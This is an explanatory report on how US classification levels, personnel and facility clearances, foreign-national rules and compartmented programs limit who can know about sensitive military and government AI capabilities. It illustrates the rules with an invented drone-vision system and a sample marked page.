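# How US security clearances and compartmented access limit who can know about sensitive AI capabilities

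## What do Confidential, Secret and Top Secret mean?

In the United States, information is classified when an authorized official decides that it would damage national security if it got out. The government sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, by how much damage the official expects. The same rules cover war plans, spy satellites, diplomatic cables and artificial intelligence, including how well the military's AI systems work and what the government learns when it secretly tests a new commercial model.

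To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know. A clearance is an official finding that the person is eligible for information up to a given level. A person has a need-to-know when whoever holds the information has decided that they require it for an official task. Some programs go further and admit only people approved by name. These restrictions all build on the information's classification level.

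### The order behind the levels

Presidents wrote most of these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a background report from December 2010, lists twenty executive orders on the subject since 1940. An executive order is a written directive from the president to the agencies, and a later president can replace it without a vote in Congress. Congress put this arrangement into law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 1995, which made the president responsible for setting procedures for access to classified information. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress controls directly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

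The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed on December 29 of that year, is still in force in late 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published in August, that the order defines the rules for all three levels. The notices that ISOO (2026) listed through early November include no announcement of an amendment or replacement.

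White House staff began a broad overhaul of the classification rules in June 2022. Their meetings identified some important improvements but produced no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise on secrecy, was still considering structural reform when it sent lawmakers its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) in May. Officials are therefore classifying AI work under rules written most of a decade before large language models appeared.

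### The three damage tests

The tests for the three levels differ only in how severe the expected damage is. For each level, an official must judge that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause that degree of damage, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

| Level | Damage to national security that disclosure could be expected to cause | Officials whose authority to classify tops out here, fiscal year 2024 |
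|---|---|---|
| Confidential | "damage" | 4 |
| Secret | "serious damage" | 963 |
| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage" | 694 |

The last column comes from ISOO. An official who can classify at one level can also classify at lower levels, so the tiny number in the Confidential row does not indicate how many Confidential documents exist.

The tests don't quantify harm, so agencies must use judgment to distinguish "serious" damage from "exceptionally grave" damage, and they judge differently. Lauren Harper makes this complaint in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. Harper notes that the State Department sometimes approves a document for release but the CIA insists that it stay secret. Harper wants Congress to have a task force define "damage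 to the national security" strictly.

The order has two rules for doubtful cases, and both favor openness. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified, and an official with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one. However, the first rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so its effect depends on whether officials follow it in practice.

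Top Secret is the highest classification level, although many people believe that TS/SCI is a fourth level above it. The Obama administration's order bars terms other than Confidential, Secret and Top Secret for classified information unless a statute provides one. SCI stands for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence material that agencies hold in separate access systems. A person with TS/SCI has a Top Secret clearance and is eligible for access to those systems. A Top Secret paragraph inside such a system met the same damage test as one outside it, but fewer people can read it.

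### Who decides, and about what

Original classification is the first decision to classify a piece of information. Only a few people, called original classification authorities, may make it. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials who receive the power from them in writing. Each authority must take training every year, including on how to avoid classifying too much, or lose the power until they do.

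Nineteen agencies told ISOO they had 1,661 of these officials in fiscal year 2024. ISOO thinks that is too many. Its inspectors visited one agency where four people held the authority and none had made a decision in nearly 15 years.

An original classification authority can classify something only if four conditions hold:

- the person making the decision actually has the authority;
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
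- the information belongs to one of eight subject categories;
- the official expects damage from disclosure and can describe it.

The eight categories are military matters, information from foreign governments, intelligence and codes, foreign relations, science and technology that bear on national security, the safeguarding of nuclear materials, the strengths and weaknesses of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. AI can fall under several of these. A model that sorts intercepted messages is an intelligence method. A test of a drone's targeting software concerns both military matters and the strengths and weaknesses of a system. Almost any military AI test result would probably fit at least one category, so in practice whether it can be classified depends mostly on the damage test.

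A scientist or contractor without the authority to classify information may produce something that seems to need classification. They must protect it as though it were classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. For example, a university team working on a defense grant would have to do this if it found that a trick with printed stickers blinds a whole family of military image-recognition systems.

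The order also prohibits officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error; to spare a person or agency embarrassment; to restrain competition; or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security either.

These bans are hard to apply when the same information is both embarrassing and useful to an enemy. If an AI system fails its field test badly, the failure embarrasses the office that bought the system and also shows an enemy how to beat it. Only the second is a valid reason to classify the failure. An outsider who sees only the stamp can't tell which reason the official acted on, and the official may not be sure either.

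Under the order, cleared people who think a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retribution. A challenger who loses inside the agency can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials that also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked for a document's release. The panel's rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them, but they are slow to arrive. In August 2026, ISOO put the backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which had reached the panel because an agency missed its deadline for answering.

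Facts that are individually unclassified can become classified when combined, if the combination reveals a connection that the separate facts don't and that connection meets the usual tests for classification. The Pentagon teaches this to its whole workforce through DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, which warns that unclassified data may become classified once aggregated. For example, ten separate notes, each recording that one base has received a certain AI tool, might all be unclassified, while a table of all ten bases is Secret.

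### How long it lasts

No information may stay classified indefinitely. When officials classify something, they must set a date or event that ends the classification. If they can't name an earlier one, the default is ten years from the decision, which they can extend to 25 if the subject is sensitive enough. Information that would reveal a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer.

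Records of permanent historical value also have a general deadline. They lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. As of December 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described Executive Order 13526 as the basis for this rule. A historically valuable AI test report written in 2026 would therefore lose its classification on December 31, 2051, at the latest.

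Agency heads can exempt specific information from automatic declassification at 25 years if it falls into one of nine categories. At least two of them could fit AI well: information whose release would impair an intelligence method in use or under development, and information whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon. Exempt records ordinarily open at 50 years, and a smaller group can stay closed for 75 years or more. An image classifier built for a weapon in 2026 may no longer count as state of the art in 2051. To exempt it under the second category, an agency would have to argue that it does, and the appeals panel can refuse.

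Declassified information does not automatically become public. Under Pentagon rules, someone must still clear unclassified information before the department releases it.

### How one decision spreads

The 1,661 officials never see most classified documents. The people who write them repeat, summarize or restate information that an official has already classified, and they copy the existing marking onto the new document. This is called derivative classification. It requires training every two years but not original classification authority, and ISOO notes that people with a clearance can generally do it.

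People who write classified documents often work from a classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are classified, at what level and for how long. An original classification authority signs the guide once, and every engineer, analyst and contractor on the program then looks up the relevant line and marks documents accordingly. Just after President Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists reported that agencies were using more than two thousand guides, and called them the "detailed operating instructions" of the system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told the Public Interest Declassification Board in May 2025 that it had merged its guidance into a single guide that its employees can search online.

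In the last government-wide count, for fiscal year 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That is roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one, but the ratio is rough because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent. ISOO found during an inspection that one agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents when it had mostly forwarded and answered emails. ISOO stopped publishing the figures because of these data problems, and no newer official total exists. The volume of classified material doesn't seem to be shrinking. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had introduced the system to cope with a growing amount of it.

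Classification guides make markings consistent, but they also spread mistakes. If a guide lists an AI program's error rates as Secret when they should be unclassified, everyone who writes about those rates will follow the rules correctly and mark them Secret. The guides are also meant to spread corrections, so agencies must review them periodically and write the appeals panel's rulings into them.

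In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found problems with eight. Two failed to give a level for each item, which is a guide's main purpose. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At another agency the guide was sound, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. ISOO did not choose the nine guides at random, and there may be thousands in total, so these results don't establish a failure rate for the whole government.

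### A marked page

Markings tell a reader what to protect, sentence by sentence if need be. Here is an invented one-page report on an invented AI system.

> **TOP SECRET**
>
> **Field test of LARKSPUR, June 2026**
>
> (U) LARKSPUR is software that finds vehicles in drone video. The Air Force tested it for four days in Nevada.
>
> (CUI) The vendor trained LARKSPUR on 2.1 million labeled images, which it bought from two suppliers.
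>
> (C) LARKSPUR found 88 percent of parked trucks in clear weather and 61 percent in haze.
>
> (S) LARKSPUR missed nearly every truck that sat under netting with a broken-stripe pattern.
>
> (TS) In its first six hours, the current war plan for the region relies on LARKSPUR alone to find mobile missile launchers.
>
> Classified by: A. Example, test engineer
>
> Derived from: LARKSPUR Security Classification Guide, February 3, 2025
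>
> Declassify on: February 3, 2035
>
> **TOP SECRET**

The words at the top and bottom of the page give the highest level found anywhere on it. The letters in front of each paragraph, called portion marks, show how that paragraph would be marked on its own: unclassified, controlled unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. An enemy who read the Confidential paragraph would learn to move trucks in haze. The Secret paragraph would let that enemy defeat the software at any time with cheap netting, and the Top Secret paragraph would reveal when doing so could decide a war.

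All of these decisions came from the guide (also invented), which already had a line for detection rates, another for conditions that defeat the software, and a third for the software's role in war plans. The engineer matched each paragraph to a line, then filled in the block at the foot, which lists the person who applied the markings, the source of the decision and the date the classification ends. That date is ten years after an official signed the guide.

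Because of the last paragraph, a colleague with a Secret clearance is not allowed to have the report, even though that clearance covers the other four paragraphs. The order tells authors to avoid this whenever practicable, by moving a small amount of highly classified material into a separate addendum or by writing a version at the lowest level possible. With the war plan in an addendum, the rest of the report would be Secret. The sentence about netting stays classified even if someone pastes it into an email with no markings, because the level applies to the information itself.

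ISOO checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them, which leaves a reader who doubts the marking with no way to trace it back to the official who made the decision. Other documents had the wrong duration or a faulty "classified by" line. The 34 percent figure doesn't measure how much the government overclassifies.

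### What falls outside the three levels

The second paragraph of the LARKSPUR report is marked "CUI", for controlled unclassified information. This is unclassified information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, holds or creates, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect. Personal records and police investigations are typical examples. CUI has no damage test and isn't a weaker version of Confidential. It comes from a separate directive, Executive Order 13556, which replaced the different labels that agencies had each invented.

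The replacement is far from finished. Agencies were supposed to have CUI policies by the end of 2020, but only half of the 82 that ISOO tracks had them by the end of fiscal year 2024, partly because many slowed down when the White House began to consider revising the order. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, gave the end of 2029 as its target. ISOO has also begun to treat CUI and classified information together. Its March 2026 notice covers agencies' use of both with AI tools, and in it ISOO (2026) concedes that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance.

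Whether a record is classified or only marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) affects how easily people outside government can get it. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let the defense secretary withhold CUI from people who request it. The proposal suggests that the CUI label alone is not enough to refuse a request. If Congress passed the law, much unclassified information about military AI could become about as hard for the public to get as a Confidential memo.

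Company trade secrets are a third category. An AI developer may guard its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, more closely than many offices guard a Secret document, but no official has applied a damage test to them, and the developer chooses which employees see them. If the developer gives trade secrets to an agency, the agency may have to handle its copy as CUI, since the program covers proprietary business information. That is why the paragraph about LARKSPUR's training images is marked CUI. The vendor's competitors would like to know where the images came from, but an enemy would learn little from it.

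## How do people and companies get cleared?

Before someone at a private company can read a classified document, the government must approve both the person and the company. The rules for both are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Suppose the maker of LARKSPUR, the invented drone software from the marked page above, wants one of its engineers to fix the program so that striped netting no longer defeats it. The test result showing this weakness is Secret, so she isn't yet allowed to know about it.

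### Three conditions for access

The engineer may see the result once three conditions hold:

- she has a clearance for Secret information;
- she has signed a nondisclosure agreement;
- she has a need-to-know.

Executive Order 13526 sets the same conditions for government employees. A contracting company also can't show its staff anything above the level of its own clearance.

The engineer's nondisclosure agreement is with the government, not her employer. She must sign it in front of a witness before she sees anything classified. If she refuses, the company must deny her access and report the refusal. The agreement still binds her after she changes jobs or gives up her clearance.

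Need-to-know applies to each piece of information separately. A colleague with the same clearance who works on different software has no need to read about the netting, so whoever holds the result should refuse to share it. The engineer could get a Top Secret clearance and still not be entitled to read the paragraph about the war plan, because she can fix the software without knowing where the Air Force will use it. Some material also requires a read-in, which admits a named person to a compartment through a briefing and a signed agreement.

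### One engineer's clearance

The engineer can't apply for a clearance on her own. Her company must decide that its contract requires her to see classified information, and then ask the government to investigate her. The company may not request clearances just to build up a pool of cleared employees. It can start the process before her first day, but only if she has accepted a written job offer and will begin work within 45 days of becoming eligible.

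The applicant proves her citizenship, gives her fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about matters such as past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. The company's security officer may check that the form is complete, but may not share her answers within the company or use them for anything else.

Investigators then check records and, if the case requires it, interview people who know the applicant. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some agencies also require a polygraph.

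In the next step, adjudication, an official reads the findings and decides whether her access would be "clearly consistent" with national security. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions. Adjudicators across the government use thirteen common guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money problems and drug use. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which is the reverse of the rule for doubts about classifying information.

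If nothing in her file raises a concern, the government can let the engineer start early by granting temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance, for up to a year while the full investigation continues. A temporary Secret clearance would let her read the netting result, but it doesn't cover nuclear weapons information or the codes and equipment that protect government communications. The government can withdraw it at any time, and she can't appeal.

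The government keeps checking people after they get a clearance. It used to reinvestigate them every several years, but it now uses continuous vetting, which automatically searches public and government records and sends an alert when it finds something such as an arrest. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group in charge of vetting reform, records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

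The number of alert cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how DCSA handles alerts, and that the agency was collecting more data on how it resolves them. If the government suspends or revokes the engineer's eligibility, her company must cut off her access immediately.

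### How long it takes

Contractors now wait longer for a decision than for the investigation. An initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee takes 243 days, according to *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance Q1 2026 Update* (2026) from ClearanceJobs, a recruiting and news site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision, called adjudication, 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. The totals have risen from 227 and 156 days in the last quarter of 2025.

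The figures for the whole government are lower. The Performance Accountability Council reports that in the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret access, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret access. Its targets are 75 and 40 days.

Investigations have become much faster. DCSA took 157 days to investigate a high-risk case in the summer of 2025 and 67 days in the spring of 2026, or 82 days including the slowest cases. But contractors now wait longer overall because adjudication has slowed.

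Older figures understate how long clearances took. Agencies were supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases overall and average the rest. GAO found that from 2020 to 2024 DCSA also dropped the slowest tenth within each phase, which made every phase look shorter. The mistake affected 95 percent of the clearances the government completed. The published times also left out as many as 15 days applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms. DCSA says it has fixed its method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

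People applying to intelligence agencies can expect a longer wait. The U.S. Intelligence Community's applicant guide, *Security Clearance Process*, puts the average at 9 to 12 months and says that already having a clearance may not shorten the wait.

### How many people have clearances

The latest published count by clearance level appears to be from October 1, 2019, and is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

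| Level | People eligible | Of these, people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret | 2,859,877 | 1,697,798 |
| Top Secret | 1,384,060 | 1,251,958 |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 |

The last column counts people whom the government had also briefed and given access to classified information. The other 1.3 million had passed their investigations but had no current access. Many of them served in military jobs that might suddenly require it. At least a million of those eligible worked for contractors.

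The number of cleared people has probably grown since 2019. The Pentagon's count of eligible people rose from roughly 4.6 million in fiscal year 2021 to 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. However, that count includes people who have left but remain eligible, and it omits four large intelligence agencies, so it can't simply replace the 2019 total. The underlying data are also poor. When GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete.

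These totals say little about how many people know a particular secret, because access to each one also depends on need-to-know.

### Clearing the company

The engineer can't use her clearance at a company that has none. A company's clearance, called a facility clearance, is a finding that the business may have access to classified information. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and it must need the access for actual government work. The rule lets a sponsor begin while the company is still bidding, so a startup doesn't have to win a contract before it can seek the clearance that the contract requires.

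The company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Three of its people must be cleared: the senior manager in charge, the facility security officer who runs day-to-day security, and the official responsible for guarding against insider threats. The last two must be U.S. citizens. The government may allow other executives and directors to go without clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. An AI company could therefore do classified work without some of its directors knowing about it.

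A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and procedures before it can store classified information. Without that approval, the engineer might have to travel to an Air Force site to read the test result. Companies aren't allowed to use their facility clearances in advertising, but they can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Outsiders often have to infer from job listings which AI companies do classified work.

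The contract determines what classified material the company may hold. An agency attaches DD Form 254, a security form, to each classified contract. The form states the required clearance level, whether the company will keep classified material on its premises, and whether the work involves special categories such as intelligence or nuclear weapons information. It also identifies the classification guidance to follow, which would be the LARKSPUR guide for this contract. A company with a Top Secret facility clearance and a contract for Secret work has no right to Top Secret material under that contract.

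The government also looks at foreign ownership, control or influence. It checks whether a foreign investor, lender or customer has enough power over the company to access classified information or disrupt classified work. Foreign money doesn't automatically disqualify a company, and the eCFR lists remedies that depend on how much power the investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | Limits on the company's classified work |
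|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't put anyone on the board | The board certifies each year that the investor has no access | None listed |
| Is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement, with at least one cleared American as an outside director | None |
| Controls the company and keeps a minority voice on the board | Special security agreement | Top Secret and other especially sensitive information may require a finding that access serves the national interest |
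| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Cleared Americans vote the shares through a trust or proxy agreement | None |

An AI company that gave a foreign sovereign wealth fund a board seat would probably need a security control agreement. DCSA aims to finish 90 percent of its facility clearance and foreign ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and to have any remedy in place within 45 days on average, but reviews may take longer.

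### Foreign nationals

Only U.S. citizens can get a clearance, so green card holders are excluded. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 set that rule in 1995. A foreign government may be able to pressure its own citizens through its laws or their families, and American investigators often can't check the background of someone who has lived mostly abroad. Naturalized citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the United States, although relatives overseas may complicate their cases.

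The exception is a limited access authorization, which the government can grant when a foreign national has rare skills that a particular contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable American is readily available. It goes no higher than Secret, excludes intelligence and nuclear weapons information, and covers only material that the United States could release to the person's own country. If LARKSPUR's best vision researcher were Canadian, she might in principle get permission to read the netting result once officials had approved its release to Canada, but she could never read the paragraph about the war plan.

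The citizenship rule particularly affects AI companies because much of their talent comes from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, found that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the national security law site Just Security.

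That figure covers only leading researchers and includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so it isn't the share who can't get clearances. The companies don't publish figures, so nobody outside can say what fraction of a given lab's researchers the rule excludes.

### Outside experts in a crisis

Clearance rules also make it hard for the government to borrow experts in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers crises such as the theft of a powerful model or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which agencies would need specialists within days or weeks. Most of those specialists work outside government. Even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence generally takes at least six months and often a year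 or more.

Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but experts told LawAI that transferring one can take weeks or months. Transfers within the Pentagon take about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, so the delays seem to occur mainly between agencies. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can't do much useful work.

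Past drug use is another obstacle. Many states have legalized marijuana, and LawAI says drug use is more common in places like Silicon Valley. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use that ended several years ago. An engineer who doesn't know which standard she will face may decide not to apply.

LawAI's main proposal is a national reserve corps of AI experts who would get their clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, and report for duty when an emergency began. LawAI also suggests retainer contracts with experts, faster clearances, and more consistent rules on past drug use. Its evidence on how agencies behave comes largely from interviews, and no AI crisis has yet tested the argument. But clearances would still be far too slow for an emergency, even though the government-wide average for high-risk positions has improved since the study, from 220 days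 in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026.

In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to share classified information with people who aren't otherwise eligible, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The order doesn't restrict this to U.S. citizens. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, so the exception would suit an urgent call with three engineers better than a month of joint work on a classified network.

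A reserve corps would do little to help foreign experts get cleared, and LawAI left them out of its study. The corps would also draw on companies that foreign intelligence services already target, so faster vetting could let in people it is meant to keep out. Clearing reservists before a crisis avoids much of that risk because investigators would have time for a full investigation.

### The 2026 debate over foreign staff

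Employees don't need clearances to work on a company's own unclassified models. But in 2026, Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced ones. The industry objected, and that June's executive order did not include the ban, according to reporting that Just Security cites. The same month, a short-lived export-control order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two of its models. A week earlier, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had offered willing AI companies government help vetting their staff.

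AI companies have reason to worry about spies. Anthropic has said in a securities filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for teams that watch for risks among its staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. A ban based on nationality would not reliably stop applicants with false identities, because they could claim to be American.

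The Just Security article argues for vetting people according to what they can access. Most employees would get only basic checks. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about their foreign travel, contacts and finances, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. The article also argues that a general ban would drive researchers to competitors, especially in China. It doesn't show how often such checks would catch a spy, and a company can't search government intelligence files as a clearance investigator can.

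California law also makes it harder for companies to screen applicants. When an employer uses certain outside background reports, it must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers and offer a copy. A counterespionage specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because the applicant shouldn't see the result. If the government ran the check, it could withhold the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation.

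Export law can keep foreign employees out of some work even if they pass vetting. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For military technical data, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data, so it may have to keep employees who are Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests.

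## How do compartments limit access to a small named group?

A compartment is a body of classified information that only people on an access list may see. A clearance makes someone eligible for the list but doesn't put them on it.

The United States has two main compartment systems. The intelligence agencies run controlled access programs, which include all Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and the Department of Defense runs special access programs. The same section of Executive Order 13526 authorizes both, but access to one system gives no access to the other. The detailed rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Controlled Access Programs*, a directive that replaced a 2015 version, and the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024).

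| | Intelligence agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | Control system | Umbrella |
| Lower tiers | Compartments and sub-compartments | Compartments and sub-compartments |
| Who approves a new one | The director of national intelligence or the principal deputy director | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, or for some lower tiers the director of the Pentagon's special access office |
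| Accredited rooms | SCIFs | Special access program facilities |
| Main record of who has access | A database called Scattered Castles | The Joint Access Database Environment |

### The legal test

Under the Obama administration's order, six officials and their principal deputies can create a special access program: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The president can authorize others. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find two things:

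- the information is exceptionally vulnerable or faces an exceptional threat;
- the normal rules for access at its classification level aren't enough to protect it.

The test doesn't require the information to be Top Secret. The Pentagon has programs that protect only Secret information, and people with Secret clearances can join them. A technician with a Secret clearance may therefore have access to information that is withheld from a colleague with a Top Secret clearance.

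LARKSPUR's weakness to striped netting would be a plausible candidate for a compartment. It is cheap to exploit, and dozens of people at the vendor and in the Air Force might have a need to know under the ordinary rules for Secret information. LARKSPUR's lower detection rate in haze would be a much weaker candidate, since an enemy can't control the weather.

The order also says the number of people with access should be "reasonably small", but gives no figure. Officials must review every program each year to decide whether it still qualifies.

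The test is stricter for the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence must justify a new program in writing and consider whether another way of limiting access would be enough. The director must also consider whether the program would harm planning or operations by keeping information from people who could use it.

### SCI and its control systems

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), also known as ICD 703, defines SCI as intelligence that is about, or derived from, "sources, methods or analytical processes" and that agencies must keep inside a formal access control system. This definition could easily cover AI. For example, the accuracy of a model that sorts intercepted phone calls could be SCI even if the agency bought the underlying model from a company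 that sells it to anyone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) gives three examples of control systems: Special Intelligence (SI), which protects intercepted communications; Talent Keyhole (TK), which protects intelligence from satellites and other overhead collection; and the Human Intelligence Control System (HCS), which protects human sources. Each system can have compartments, and each compartment can have sub-compartments, which are normally the lowest level.

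These systems work alongside the classification levels, and most of the compartments hold Top Secret material. A page marked TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN holds Top Secret information from the SI system that foreigners may not see. NOFORN is a dissemination control, which restricts where a document may go and doesn't create another compartment.

Many controlled access programs have unclassified names, although their contents are classified. Two people can use a program's code name to check that they are both on its access list without describing what the program protects. A central office keeps a registry of the names and makes sure that no two programs use the same one.

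Until recently, the director of national intelligence could let program managers at individual agencies create compartments and sub-compartments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the current directive, the director or principal deputy must approve each one. Those two officials must also renew every program annually. If they don't, the program ends and its information moves to another program or returns to ordinary classification rules.

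A person must pass two stages to see SCI. The first is eligibility, which agencies decide under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Personnel Security Standards and Procedures Governing Eligibility for Access* (2008), known as ICD 704. Someone with TS/SCI on their résumé has passed this stage. They take on extra duties, such as reporting close contacts with foreigners and, in most cases, getting approval for private trips abroad.

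The second stage is access to a particular control system or compartment. Cleared people with a justified need-to-know are generally eligible, but the director or principal deputy can limit access further by setting a fixed number of places, called billets, or by restricting it to named people or particular positions. A control system may therefore be open to much of an agency's workforce while one of its sub-compartments is open to only a handful of people.

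### SCIFs

People may store, use and discuss SCI only in approved places, usually a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or a whole building. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2010, set uniform physical and technical standards for SCIFs, partly so that agencies could use one another's facilities.

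Being allowed into a SCIF doesn't entitle a person to everything inside. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets rules for Pentagon staff who borrow a SCIF to discuss a special access program. They must use a private office or conference room, everyone in it must be in the program, and they must make sure that nobody outside can overhear. If a participant doesn't have access to the SCI compartments in use there, someone must escort them the whole time. These rules apply even if everyone in the SCIF has a Top Secret clearance.

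### Special access programs at the Pentagon

The Pentagon groups similar secrets under umbrella programs, then divides each umbrella into compartments and sub-compartments. A person admitted to a program normally gains access to everything below it, so someone admitted at the umbrella level can learn many secrets at once.

Suppose the Air Force wants to put LARKSPUR's netting weakness into a special access program. It asks the Pentagon's special access office to open a numbered project. The project goes under a standing umbrella that holds programs only while officials are setting them up or closing them down. The Air Force then has 45 days to submit a written plan that describes the information in plain language and explains why ordinary security isn't enough and when the extra protection should end.

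A working group of special access directors from the armed services and other Pentagon offices considers the plan. If the information meets the legal test, the group tries to fit it into an existing program, since new umbrellas and compartments are supposed to be rare. The deputy secretary of defense must approve any program that protects new and novel information. The project ends after 210 days without a decision unless officials have granted a waiver.

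The plan must also propose whether to acknowledge the program. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps the details classified. Nobody may confirm the existence of an unacknowledged program to a person who isn't authorized to know. A waived program is an unacknowledged one with even tighter access, for which the defense secretary has waived the normal reports to Congress.

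Contractors on a new acknowledged program normally get an unclassified security form, marked CUI (controlled unclassified information), with a classified addendum. For an unacknowledged program, the form itself is classified, so an outsider can't learn about the work from it.

Intelligence agencies can also have unacknowledged programs, but only if a statute requires one or if disclosing the program's existence would reveal part of what it protects. For example, if a country learned of a program for reading its encrypted messages, it would know to change its codes.

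The Pentagon also sorts programs by how widely it wants to share them. Joint Force Integration programs protect capabilities that different parts of the military need to use together. Strategic Enabler programs have tighter limits. Someone already in one Joint Force Integration program can often join another of the same sensitivity without a new eligibility decision, as long as they need to know about it, but Strategic Enabler programs don't allow this.

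Officials sometimes decide they have put too much information in compartments. The Pentagon rewrote its rules for classifying space programs because the old ones dated back about 20 years. John Plumb, then its top official for space policy, said that moving anything from special access to ordinary Top Secret "brings massive value to the warfighter", according to ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*. He also hoped the change would eventually let the United States share more with its allies.

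### From nomination to debriefing

If the netting result moves into a special access program, the engineer from LARKSPUR's maker must also get onto the program's access list before she can see it. The Department of Defense manual sets out the steps:

1. Someone already in the program nominates her and explains in writing why she needs access. She can't nominate herself.
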